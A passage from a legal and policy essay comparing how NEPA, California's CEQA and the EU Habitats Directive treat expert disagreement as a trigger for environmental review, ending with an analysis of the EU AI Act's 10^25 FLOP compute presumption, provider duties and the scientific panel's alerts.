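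The strongest objection came only after the appeal, so neither court answered it directly. Dakota Access asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the D.C. Circuit had replaced ordinary deference to agencies with a requirement that they convince judges. The government opposed the request but shared some of the concern. In *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*, filed in December 2021, Prelogar, Kim and colleagues warned against a rule that an agency must settle every disagreement among experts. Under such a rule, they argued, opponents could always "create a controversy" by suing and submitting an affidavit from a hired expert, and the short assessment would become meaningless. The Supreme Court had held in 1989 that an agency may rely on its own qualified experts even if a court finds the other side more persuasive.

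Prelogar and colleagues proposed a narrower reading of the decision. In their view, the Corps lost because it had failed to address the criticisms adequately, and courts have long set decisions aside for that reason. This fits the record well, since the Corps had passed over at least one specific point in each of the four disputes. It is harder to say what should happen when the agency gives a good answer and competent experts still disagree. Tatel's remarks about winter suggest that he would have sided with the agency in that case. But Boasberg thought that *Semonite* arguably allowed a court to find controversy simply because experts were still making concrete objections after the agency had revised its work. Under that version, critics really could prolong a dispute indefinitely by continuing to object. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving the question open.

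### The pipeline kept running

Boasberg had also cancelled the easement and ordered Dakota Access to empty the pipeline by August 2020. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order for a full statement and the cancellation of the easement. Dakota Access argued that the easement should stand because the Corps would probably approve the crossing again. Tatel replied that the court had to consider whether the Corps could justify skipping the full statement. Otherwise, an agency that felt sure of the outcome would have little reason to delay construction while it did the study.

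The court reversed the shutdown order, however, because Boasberg had not made the findings that an injunction requires. The pipeline therefore kept carrying oil while encroaching on federal land. In May 2021, as Prelogar and colleagues recount, Boasberg refused to grant an injunction because the tribes had not shown irreparable harm. They had shown that the assessment was inadequate, but not that the pipeline was about to fail. Federal data for 2010 to 2020 include only one leak, of 1.7 barrels, from crude oil pipelines installed with the same drilling technique. That is good evidence for the Corps's view that a spill at the crossing was unlikely.

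The Corps expected to finish the full statement by November 2022 but published it in December 2025. The 464-page statement compared five options, including removing the pipeline from the crossing and rerouting it, according to Aberdeen Insider's *US Army Corps says oil should keep flowing through Dakota Access Pipeline*. The Corps preferred to let the oil flow under new conditions. It accepted that any environmental harm might fall disproportionately on tribal citizens, many of whom live more than 20 miles from a grocery store, according to Kiowa County Press' *US Army Corps study says oil should keep flowing through Dakota Access*. Dakota Access would have to plan food deliveries in case a spill damaged hunting and fishing. The tribe replied that the statement "does not remedy" its concerns about safety or sovereignty, according to Buffalo's Fire's *Army Corps recommends Dakota Access Pipeline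 continue operating with added conditions* (2025).

The Corps granted the easement in May 2026. Its conditions include better leak detection, more groundwater monitoring and an evaluation of the leak detection system by outside experts, according to CBS News' *Nearly a decade after Standing Rock protests, Dakota Access Pipeline wins federal approval to stay*. The full statement therefore led to the same basic decision as the short assessment, but the Corps tightened the part of the project that critics had attacked first. The conditions came almost nine years after the oil began to flow, and a serious spill in the meantime would have made the study pointless. A trigger does much less to prevent harm if the project can operate during the assessment.

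### The rules change

By then, the Council on Environmental Quality had abandoned the factor on which the tribes won. Its revised regulations, which applied to reviews begun after September 14, 2020, dropped most of the ten intensity factors in favour of what it called a simpler and more flexible approach. Prelogar and colleagues quote its reason for removing "highly controversial", which was that the extent of controversy "is subjective and is not dispositive of effects' significance". Calling controversy subjective is odd, because courts had spent almost fifty years distinguishing disputes about evidence from mere opposition. The Council was right that a dispute about an effect doesn't prove the effect is large, but the old factor never required such proof.

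Congress then changed the Act in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. An agency must now write a full statement if a project has a reasonably foreseeable significant effect. If the project has no such effect, or if the significance of the effect "is unknown", the agency writes a short assessment unless an exclusion applies. An unknown effect therefore leads first to a short assessment, as it usually did under the old system. The Act does not specify what the agency must do if the effect is still unknown after that. In *Semonite* and *Standing Rock*, the D.C. Circuit had said that Congress intended the full statement for exactly this situation, where an effect remains uncertain and controversial after a short assessment.

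The 2023 law gives agencies another reason not to pursue a dispute very far. When choosing the level of review, an agency needs to do new scientific research only if the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are reasonable. Congress also set page limits and a two-year deadline for full statements. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that favours lighter review, complains that the deadline has little effect because agencies can extend it themselves.

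In 2024, the Council restored a list of intensity factors but asked whether effects were "highly uncertain" instead of "controversial", which was close to the old fifth factor. An expert can still show that an effect is uncertain by exposing a gap in an agency's data. The wording suits a case like *Semonite* less well, because the Corps and its critics were both quite sure of opposite conclusions. In 2025, the Council withdrew all its NEPA regulations, which left agencies to apply the statute through their own procedures.

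### Seven County and deference

The Supreme Court changed the other half of the test, the court's role, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Seven counties in Utah wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board held six public meetings and wrote a 3,600-page impact statement before approving the railway. The D.C. Circuit overturned the approval because the Board had not fully analysed the extra oil drilling the railway might encourage, or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast some 1,300 miles away. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8 to 0.

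The Court held that an agency need not analyse the effects of separate projects that others might build outside its authority. Its remarks on deference apply more widely. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's account of the opinion, courts should accept an agency's choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness" and defer most when the agency makes scientific predictions or decides what qualifies as significant. The Court also repeated an earlier statement that agencies decide whether to prepare a full statement according to how useful the new information would be to them. These remarks bear directly on the step that the controversy factor used to govern.

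When Boasberg ruled in 2020, the Corps had not written an impact statement, and the lawsuit challenged that omission. The Washington Legal Foundation nevertheless cites his decision as an example of judges nitpicking impact statements. The Supreme Court was reviewing a very long impact statement, so it did not need to decide how much deference an agency deserves when it declines to write one.

Still, some of *Standing Rock* would be hard to repeat. Using industry-wide data instead of the operator's record looks like a technical choice that a court must now respect if the agency explains it. The Corps would be in a weaker position on leak detection, where it ignored a relevant federal study. *Seven County* also makes Tatel's approach to remedies harder to defend. The Supreme Court said that a flaw in an impact statement may not justify cancelling an approval without some reason to think that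 a better study might change the agency's decision. Tatel had regarded the likelihood of eventual approval as the wrong question, though in his case the agency had prepared no impact statement at all.

The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe is now litigating under these less favourable rules. Mindock (2026) reports in *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues to shut down Dakota Access pipeline* that the tribe filed a new suit on October 9, 2026, to overturn the May decision. The tribe argues that the Corps underestimated the chance of a rupture and overestimated its ability to contain one. The stakes are also higher because the latest approvals raise the pipeline's capacity from 570,000 to 1.1 million barrels a day. The disputes are much the same as in 2020, but the Corps has since written the full statement, so the tribe can no longer win by showing that the experts' disagreement calls for one.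 It has to show that the study or the approval was unlawful.

### What is still law

*Semonite* and *Standing Rock* interpret a regulation that no longer exists. Even in 2021, Prelogar and colleagues pointed out that the factor mattered only for a "closed and diminishing set" of reviews under the old rules. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, still requires an agency to examine the relevant evidence and explain its choice, and a court can set aside a decision that ignores an important criticism. But neither NEPA nor any Council regulation now makes a serious dispute among experts a reason in itself to require the full statement.

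That part of the test can serve only as a model for new legislation. Under it, a specific and competent criticism creates a presumption that closer study is needed, which the agency can rebut with a good enough answer. A legislature that adopted it would have to settle what the American courts left unclear, including who judges the answer and whether critics may keep raising new objections after the agency has given one.

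## Lower bars for expert disagreement in California and the European Union

Under the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA), an agency must prepare a full study if substantial evidence supports a fair argument that a project may have a significant effect, even if other substantial evidence points the other way. This largely avoids the question of whether the agency has answered its critics well enough. The European Union sets an even lower bar for projects that might affect its protected wildlife sites, and unresolved scientific doubt can also stop such a project altogether.

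CEQA binds state and local agencies, including cities that approve private buildings. Unless a project is exempt, the agency conducts an initial study. If it finds no evidence of a significant effect, it issues a short document called a negative declaration. Otherwise it must prepare an environmental impact report, the equivalent of NEPA's full statement. A developer can often avoid the report by agreeing to changes that clearly remove any significant effect. The agency then issues a "mitigated" negative declaration.

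### Two test wells in Pacific Palisades

The rule comes from Tobriner's opinion for the California Supreme Court in *No Oil, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles* (1974). Occidental Petroleum wanted to drill two test wells in Los Angeles, across a highway from a state beach and near the foot of a bluff with a history of landslides. The city council voted eight to six to allow the drilling without an impact report, and four non-profits sued.

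Their experts were two professors. Paul Witherspoon, a petroleum geologist, said that a blowout, an uncontrolled burst of oil under pressure, might pollute the beach and harbour. George Tauxe, a specialist in soil mechanics, testified that the bluff was unstable. Occidental's geologist replied that there was no danger of a blowout unless people or machinery failed. Its seismologist said the drilling would shake the base of the bluff less than the traffic already did.

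The trial judge told the council to ask whether there was a reasonable possibility of a "momentous or important effect of a permanent or long enduring nature". The council decided by eight votes to seven that the wells would have no significant effect. The Supreme Court set aside the ordinances that allowed the drilling. Tobriner held that the judge's test was far too demanding and that an agency must prepare a report whenever substantial evidence supports a fair argument that a project may have a significant effect.

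Tobriner relied partly on Judge Henry Friendly's dissent in *Hanly*, the New York jail case. Friendly thought an agency should not be able to decide a doubtful case without the detailed study that might remove the doubt. Tobriner applied this to the geologists' disagreement. The council could not tell who was right, and an impartial report would help it find out. He added that serious public controversy about a project's environmental effects itself made a report "desirable".

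Justice Clark dissented. He pointed out that Occidental had offered evidence that blowouts occurred at only 0.2 percent of urban drill sites, that the whole operation would last 90 days, and that the wells were meant to produce the data needed for a proper study of commercial drilling. Any rule that requires assessment first faces this difficulty, because some risks are hard to study without a small trial. Tobriner acknowledged in a footnote that a study must be written late enough to have something to report but early enough to influence the decision. He left open how this timing problem applied to commercial drilling, but he did not exempt the trial itself from assessment, because it carried its own risk of a blowout.

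### What counts as substantial evidence

California Public Resources Code section 21082.2 limits abuse of the fair-argument rule by defining substantial evidence as "facts, reasonable assumptions predicated upon facts, and expert opinion supported by facts". The definition excludes argument, speculation, unsubstantiated opinion and clearly inaccurate evidence. It also excludes social or economic effects unconnected with a physical change, so a shopkeeper's fear of competition doesn't count.

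Under the same section, public controversy about a project's environmental effects "shall not require" a report if there is no substantial evidence that the project may have a significant effect. This limits Tobriner's remark about controversy, which some officials had taken further than he did. A 1982 rule for the state's housing agency, *Decision to Prepare an EIR* in the California Code of Regulations, requires a report whenever there is "serious public controversy" about a project's environmental effect. The rule conflicts with the statute but was still in the code in December 2024.

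The state's guidelines for applying CEQA contain a separate rule for disagreement among experts. The California Code of Regulations' *Determining the Significance of the Environmental Effects Caused by a Project* limits this rule to marginal cases, where it is unclear whether there is substantial evidence of a significant effect. If there is "disagreement among expert opinion supported by facts" about the significance of an effect, the agency "shall treat the effect as significant" and prepare a report. When there is clearly substantial evidence of harm, the ordinary fair-argument rule already requires the report, whether or not any expert disagrees.

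Under California's fair argument test, courts also give agencies much less deference than federal courts do under NEPA. Opponents must point to evidence in the agency's own record. Whether that evidence amounts to a fair argument is a question of law, which judges decide for themselves.

Evidence need not come from experts, but whether a layperson's comments count depends on the subject. In *Georgetown Preservation Society v. County of El Dorado* (2018), residents objected that a shop's size and appearance would clash with a historic district. The court held that their comments went beyond mere controversy and supported a fair argument. CEQA Developments' *Filtering the CEQA Noise* (2018) describes another case from that year, in which a court rejected neighbours' predictions about noise from a youth housing project in Santa Rosa because noise can involve technical questions that the neighbours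 weren't qualified to answer.

### Rare plants and old petrol tanks

Experts succeeded in a 2009 case about a 20-acre development in Cameron Park, in the Sierra Nevada foothills, on a site with eight rare plant species. El Dorado County issued a mitigated negative declaration on condition that the developer pay $135,000 in fees for plant conservation and preserve about six acres as habitat, according to CP&DR's *Mitigation Fee Program Must Get Environmental Review, Court Decides* (2009). The plan also involved transplanting and propagating thousands of ceanothus shrubs.

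Biologists from state and federal agencies and the California Native Plant Society testified that nobody had shown that this technique would work. The society also presented evidence that the plan relied on flawed data about the plant's life cycle. CP&DR reports that the court ordered a full report even though building had already begun. The experts' criticism of the mitigation was enough to require a full report because the plants would plainly be threatened if the mitigation failed.

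Expert evidence was less successful in *Parker Shattuck Neighbors v. Berkeley City Council*. A developer wanted to build 155 homes, with shops below, on the site of a car dealership that once had underground fuel tanks. Contractors had removed the known tanks, along with 75 tons of soil from around one of them, and the regional water board had closed the case. The city issued a mitigated negative declaration. Neighbours sued, relying on the hydrogeologist Matthew Hagemann, and lost in the appeal court. Humes (2013) explained why Hagemann's evidence was insufficient.

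Hagemann cited one groundwater sample with 9.3 micrograms of benzene per litre, when the safe level in drinking water is 1, and another with 14 micrograms of 1,2-dichloroethane, a suspected carcinogen with a safe level of 0.5. He said that vapours might seep into the new homes and recommended a study to find out. The court answered that "a suggestion to investigate further is not evidence" of harm. He also warned about construction workers, but nobody would be drinking the water. The samples were within the water board's limits for non-drinking water, and he hadn't explained why those limits were unsafe.

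Hagemann had identified a gap in what the city knew. Humes distinguished such a gap from positive evidence of an effect, which California generally requires to satisfy the rule. That distinction matters for other triggers too. It can make CEQA harder on critics than NEPA's controversy test was. At Standing Rock, the tribes' engineer won his point about winter by showing that the Corps had left something out of its analysis. He might have lost in a California court if he had offered nothing more.

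An earlier California decision, *Sundstrom v. County of Mendocino* (1988), stops agencies from defeating a fair argument by collecting no data. If an agency has failed to investigate, a court may draw broader inferences from what little evidence there is.

### A wedding venue and a quiet test

In *Keep Our Mountains Quiet v. County of Santa Clara* (2015), the California Court of Appeal applied the rule even though the agency had expert studies on its side. A landowner in the Santa Cruz Mountains wanted a permit for 28 weddings and other events a year, with up to 100 guests each. Her neighbours had already heard several weddings she had held without a permit.

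Her first noise consultant found that three such weddings had complied with the county's limits. The county's consultant doubted this, because the landscape had shielded the microphones from the sound. He then staged a mock wedding with the speakers pointing away from the neighbours. The music was inaudible at all three homes where he took measurements. But he had played it at an average of 82 decibels, measured 20 feet from the speakers, and he had earlier written that wedding bands and DJs typically play at 85 to 88.

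The decisive evidence on the music came from a couple across the canyon, who had not heard the mock wedding but had heard "pounding music" from a real one the previous summer. A video of the real wedding showed the speakers pointing away from their house. The court held that this evidence cast doubt on whether the mock wedding was a realistic test and supported a fair argument. Complying with the noise limits didn't settle the matter either, because lawful noise can still be a significant change in a quiet valley.

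The court used traffic figures from the landowner's consultant, who had counted 36 vehicles in the busiest hour and predicted that an event would add 43. The state transport department found that the road's accident rate was twice the state average, though it later said that the consultant's work satisfied its concerns. The later statement did not help the landowner, because the road was still narrow and traffic would at times more than double.

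Under *Semonite*, a court would have asked whether the county had resolved these criticisms. CEQA instead has the agency respond to them in the full report. According to the California Code of Regulations' *Standards for Adequacy of an EIR*, disagreement among experts doesn't make a report inadequate, but the report should summarise the main points of disagreement. The agency can then approve a harmful project if it makes written findings and, where necessary, explains what outweighs the harm.

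### Cockles in the Wadden Sea

The EU's 1992 Habitats Directive protects a network of sites chosen for their wildlife. Article 6(3) contains two tests, one for requiring an assessment and a stricter one for giving consent. The Court of Justice explained both in September 2004 in *Waddenzee* (C-127/02).

The Wadden Sea is a shallow coastal area in the north of the Netherlands where large numbers of birds feed. For many years, the Dutch government issued annual licences for mechanical cockle fishing, in which boats dredge the top few centimetres of the seabed. Two conservation groups argued that this damaged the seabed and took food from the birds. The Court held that each new licence could count as a new project, so the fishery was not exempt from the rule just because it was long established.

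At the first stage, the directive requires an assessment if a project is "likely to have a significant effect" on the site. The Court applied the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before they have full proof of it. An authority must therefore order an assessment if it cannot exclude a significant effect "on the basis of objective information", even if the effect is not probable. An effect is significant if it could undermine the site's conservation objectives. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, an adviser to the Court, later summarised the question at this stage as whether we should bother to check. She added that the word "significant" still excludes trivial effects.

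The second stage comes after the assessment, which must use the best scientific knowledge in the field. The authority may consent only if it is certain that the project will not harm the integrity of the site, and the Court held that it can be certain only if "no reasonable scientific doubt remains". Article 6(4) makes an exception for a project that has no alternative and is needed for an overriding public interest, but the state must then compensate for the damage elsewhere.

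These tests reverse the burden that Hagemann failed to meet. In California, opponents need evidence that an effect may occur. The directive requires evidence that rules one out, so a lack of data counts against the developer. The EU is also stricter about promises to reduce harm. In *People Over Wind* (2018), the Court held that an authority may not use mitigation measures to justify skipping the assessment, whereas California allows this through a mitigated negative declaration.

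Advocate General Juliane Kokott conceded in her opinion in *Waddenzee* that absolute certainty is rarely available in ecology. She thought an authority could be convinced that no harm would follow despite a theoretical possibility of it. The strictness of the second test in practice therefore depends on who judges whether a doubt is reasonable.

### Purely hypothetical risk

The EU courts had already addressed the opposite danger, that an authority might act on mere conjecture. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 2002), Pfizer challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council of the European Union feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to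 public health in Denmark, the country that first raised the concern.

The Court of First Instance, now the General Court, held that a precautionary measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". The available science must adequately support the existence of the risk but need not prove it. The court also rejected zero risk as a standard, since no product could meet it. But it upheld the ban because there was evidence of a mechanism by which resistance might spread, and the Council could depart from its committee's advice if its reasons were of at least comparable scientific quality.

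*Pfizer* suggests that an effect doesn't meet the "cannot be excluded" test merely because it is conceivable, although the case concerned a ban on a product and doesn't directly define when the Habitats Directive requires an assessment. If every conceivable effect counted, every project near a protected site would need an assessment and the screening step would be pointless. A critic should at least be able to describe a plausible way for the harm to occur.

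### Three experts against seven

A hypothetical project would build a pumping station beside an estuary where terns nest. Of ten qualified ecologists who study the plan, seven conclude that the noise will have no significant effect. The other three have counted nests near a similar station and conclude that breeding may fall by a fifth. In this example, the project needs a permit that brings it under each law, and in Europe the estuary is a protected site.

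Under NEPA's old controversy factor, the agency would probably have to write a full statement if it had ignored the nest counts, but it would probably win if it had explained convincingly why the other station was different. That factor no longer exists, and after *Seven County* a court would probably let the agency rely on the seven.

In California, the city must prepare a report because the three ecologists' opinion is supported by facts. This would be true even if seventy ecologists disagreed with them. The city can still approve the station afterwards.

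Under *Waddenzee*, the three also obtain an assessment, and their doubts matter again when the authority decides whether to approve the station. If the assessment finds a flaw in the counts, the authority can give approval. If the doubt is still reasonable, the authority must refuse unless the exception for overriding public interest applies.

The results change if the three have no nest counts and say only that somebody should study the noise.

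| Law | The three have nest counts | The three only ask for more study | Reasonable doubt remains after the full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA, old controversy factor | Full statement, unless the agency resolves the criticism | Probably no full statement, unless they expose a serious flaw in the agency's analysis | Agency may approve |
| NEPA now | Probably no full statement, if the agency explains its choice | Probably no full statement | Agency may approve |
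| CEQA | Full report | Probably no full report | City may approve, with written findings |
| *Waddenzee* | Assessment | Assessment, unless objective information excludes a significant effect | Authority must refuse, unless the exception applies |

None of these laws settles disagreement by counting experts, for good reason. Suppose each qualified expert has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a significant effect in a harmless project, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of n experts does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 40 percent with ten experts and 92 percent with fifty. Opponents who can keep looking will probably find an expert who supports them, and a developer can find supporters in the same way. Real experts share data and training, so their errors are not independent, but a tally still depends as much on who went looking for experts as on the project's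 actual effects. This is also the main weakness of a rule that one credible dissenter can satisfy, because such a rule relies heavily on the requirement of supporting facts to keep out mistakes.

### Cost and delay

A low bar encourages lawsuits as well as studies. CEQA Developments, a blog for practitioners, calls negative declarations "extremely vulnerable" to legal challenge because of the fair-argument rule. To reduce that risk, an agency may write a full report for a project that doesn't need one.

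Individual cases can take years, and even a developer who wins may have been paying for an empty site in the meantime. The wedding venue's owner applied for her permit in December 2008, and the county studied the project for three years before issuing the short document. In May 2015 the appeal court ruled that the county had to prepare the long one. The trial court had awarded the neighbours $145,747 in legal fees. The Berkeley developer also applied in December 2008 and won on appeal almost five years later, though part of the delay was due to the city's failure to hold a public hearing.

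California's Legislative Analyst's Office found in *California's High Housing Costs* (2015) that housing projects needing an impact report in the state's ten largest cities took an average of about two and a half years to win approval between 2004 and 2013. Those projects tend to be large and contentious, so it isn't clear how long they would have taken without CEQA.

Defenders of the law reply that lawsuits are rare. *CEQA in the 21st Century* (2016), a study by BAE Urban Economics for an environmental foundation, estimated that opponents challenged in court 0.7 percent of the projects that went through CEQA review without an exemption. This is good evidence that most projects do not end up in court, but weaker evidence about how often developers shrink or abandon projects because they fear a suit. Neither study separates the effect of the fair-argument rule from that of the rest of the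 law.

The EU's consent test has had more dramatic effects in the Netherlands. In 2019, the country's highest administrative court struck down a national scheme that allowed new nitrogen pollution near protected sites in anticipation of future reductions. The ruling held up thousands of building and farming projects. Conservationists blamed the government for letting pollution build up for decades and then relying on improvements it could not be sure of. They have a point, but the rule on consent caused the stoppage, and a law that required only an assessment would not have had the same effect.

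California responded to its housing shortage in June 2025 with two laws, AB 130 and SB 131. AB 130 exempts most housing on urban sites of up to 20 acres that meets certain conditions. SB 131 exempts other projects, including day-care centres, rural health clinics and some advanced manufacturing. If housing misses an exemption because of a single condition, SB 131 also limits the agency's review to the effects of that condition.

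An earlier bill, SB 607, would have weakened the fair-argument rule itself by letting courts uphold a negative declaration if substantial evidence supported the agency's conclusion, but legislators dropped that change. The clause on public controversy also remains in § 21082.2 of the 2026 edition of the California Public Resources Code. California kept the low bar but exempted whole categories of project from it.

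Exemptions save more time than a higher bar would, because nobody has to argue about the evidence. Environmental groups objected that a factory could now open near homes without a study. Because the legislature wrote these exemptions into the statute, even strong evidence of harm would not require a study for a project that meets the conditions. But under AB 130, developers who use the housing exemption must still check the site for contamination, which was the neighbours' concern in Berkeley.

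## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption and expert alerts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model is among the most capable if training it took a very large amount of computation. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, unless it can show that the model is an exception. For such models, the Act thus puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as *Waddenzee* did for cockle fishing. The Act also lets a panel of scientists issue an alert about any general-purpose model, regardless of how much computation its training took.

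A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and other companies build it into their products. Under the Act, a company that develops such a model and offers it in the EU is a "provider", even if its offices are elsewhere. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers. Most providers must document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk roughly means a risk of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely.

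### How the Act classifies a model

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers and officials are supposed to establish this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Because researchers don't agree on which tests to use, Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

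Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Providers have to reserve computing capacity long in advance, so they can usually predict before training ends that a model will meet the condition. If the Commission finds a model that its provider has not reported, it can classify the model itself.

The provider may rebut the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. For instance, a company might show that it used a lot of compute on a training method that failed, and that the model scores far below the leading ones. The Commission judges the argument, and if the evidence is too weak, the model stays in the category.

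A model can also enter the category by designation. The Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, which are the numerical values a model adjusts during training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
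- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, which may include biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its impact on the EU market, which the Annex presumes once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

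The Annex does not weight the criteria, so designation is largely a matter of judgment. The two criteria about users are of little help before release. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but it needs new reasons.

### Duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and it must protect the model and the machines that run it against intruders.

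The article doesn't set a deadline for completing the assessment, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't have to show that their own methods are adequate. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

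Under that chapter, a company must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it gathers evidence, tests the model and works out how harm might occur. It then compares the estimated risk with criteria for acceptable risk that it wrote beforehand, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

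The Code also requires evaluation by qualified outsiders, unless the model is no riskier than a similar one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. The company must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, though if it is acting in good faith it can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

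The assessment does not require approval. The AI Office need not have read the report before the public starts using the model, and the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, criticises this arrangement because companies still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would make companies' reports easier to compare, but a company could still openly choose a lenient standard.

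### Counting the operations

Most large language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, a standard approximation gives the number of operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as some of those that relate the tokens in a long passage to one another.

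Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had a version with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. A model of the same size would have crossed it after about 4.1 trillion tokens. Meta could have done this calculation before training began.

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the parameters used. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, built by training V3 further, and reported that it performed about as well on mathematics and programming as OpenAI's o1, then a leading model. If those results are right, a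 model close to the frontier was probably well below the threshold.

### Why compute and capability come apart

DeepSeek had trained R1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers' software rewards successful attempts. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, the compute total includes computation that improves a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Reinforcement learning therefore counts, but it may add capability far out of proportion to its share of the total. Each token takes about 2 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to learn from. Generating and learning from a trillion tokens would add only about 9 percent to the compute of the Llama model above, but might make it far better at programming.

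Computation at the time of use doesn't count towards the threshold. A developer can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. If a model finds a working solution 2 percent of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Repeated attempts work best where a computer can check the answers, as it can for many programming and hacking tasks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that computes more at the time of use. Ansari presents these figures as a possibility, not a measurement, and the ratio will differ from task to task.

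Distillation creates another gap. A developer can train a small model on a large model's outputs, giving it some of the large model's capabilities with a fraction of the compute. The recital on synthetic data seems to cover the compute used to generate those outputs, but it doesn't clearly cover the far larger amount used to train the large model.

Algorithms also improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every year, a capability that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take 5 × 10^24 in 2026, and a model could have it without triggering the presumption.

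The same fixed threshold also covers models that are no longer advanced. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years, so a model that has just crossed 10^25 may be far less capable than the most advanced models, yet the Act presumes that it matches them. Ansari reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. This would exempt the Llama model and others like it from the presumption, though it would also miss more small but capable models.

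Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, but contains no formula or timetable. Ansari listed 10^25 as still in force in September 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it by early December.

### The defence of a compute threshold

Compute is still easier to observe than most alternatives. Ansari describes it as detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of machines and a lot of power; excludable, because governments can restrict access to advanced chips; and quantifiable. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to run capability tests on.

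The compute threshold also spares small developers without having to define "small". A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach 10^25 operations. Renting it at $2 an hour would cost about $14 million, before salaries, data or failed experiments. A company that can pay this can probably afford an assessment, so a false positive does less damage than it would if the rule caught university projects.

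Critics of the compute threshold mostly want to supplement it. Ansari summarises Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that thresholds ignore how people use a model after training. Pistillo and colleagues are more sympathetic to thresholds but want capability evaluations and monitoring alongside them. Ansari would keep compute as a "pre-screen". Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to provide for changing both the metric and the threshold value. The Act partly does this by letting the Commission add benchmarks and indicators to Article 51.

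The Act also makes up for some of what the compute threshold misses once a model is in the category. The Code of Practice calls for evaluators to test the model with realistic tools and enough computation to bring out what it can do. The law doesn't address computation at the time of use, but this omission therefore matters mainly for which models enter the category. Nobody has to run those tests on a model that stays out.

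A harder problem for the defence is that companies report the figures themselves. Ansari found that no government had an independent technical way to check reported compute. Cloud companies' billing records could help, but they don't cover a developer's own machines or work split among several suppliers. Researchers have built software that identifies AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power consumption, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Counters built into the chips would be better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. For now, the main safeguard is the threat of a fine for a false answer.

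### The scientific panel and the qualified alert

The Act relies on expert judgment to catch what the compute threshold misses. The scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a particular model. These alerts are probably the closest thing in AI law to a trigger based on scientific controversy, although the two differ in important ways.

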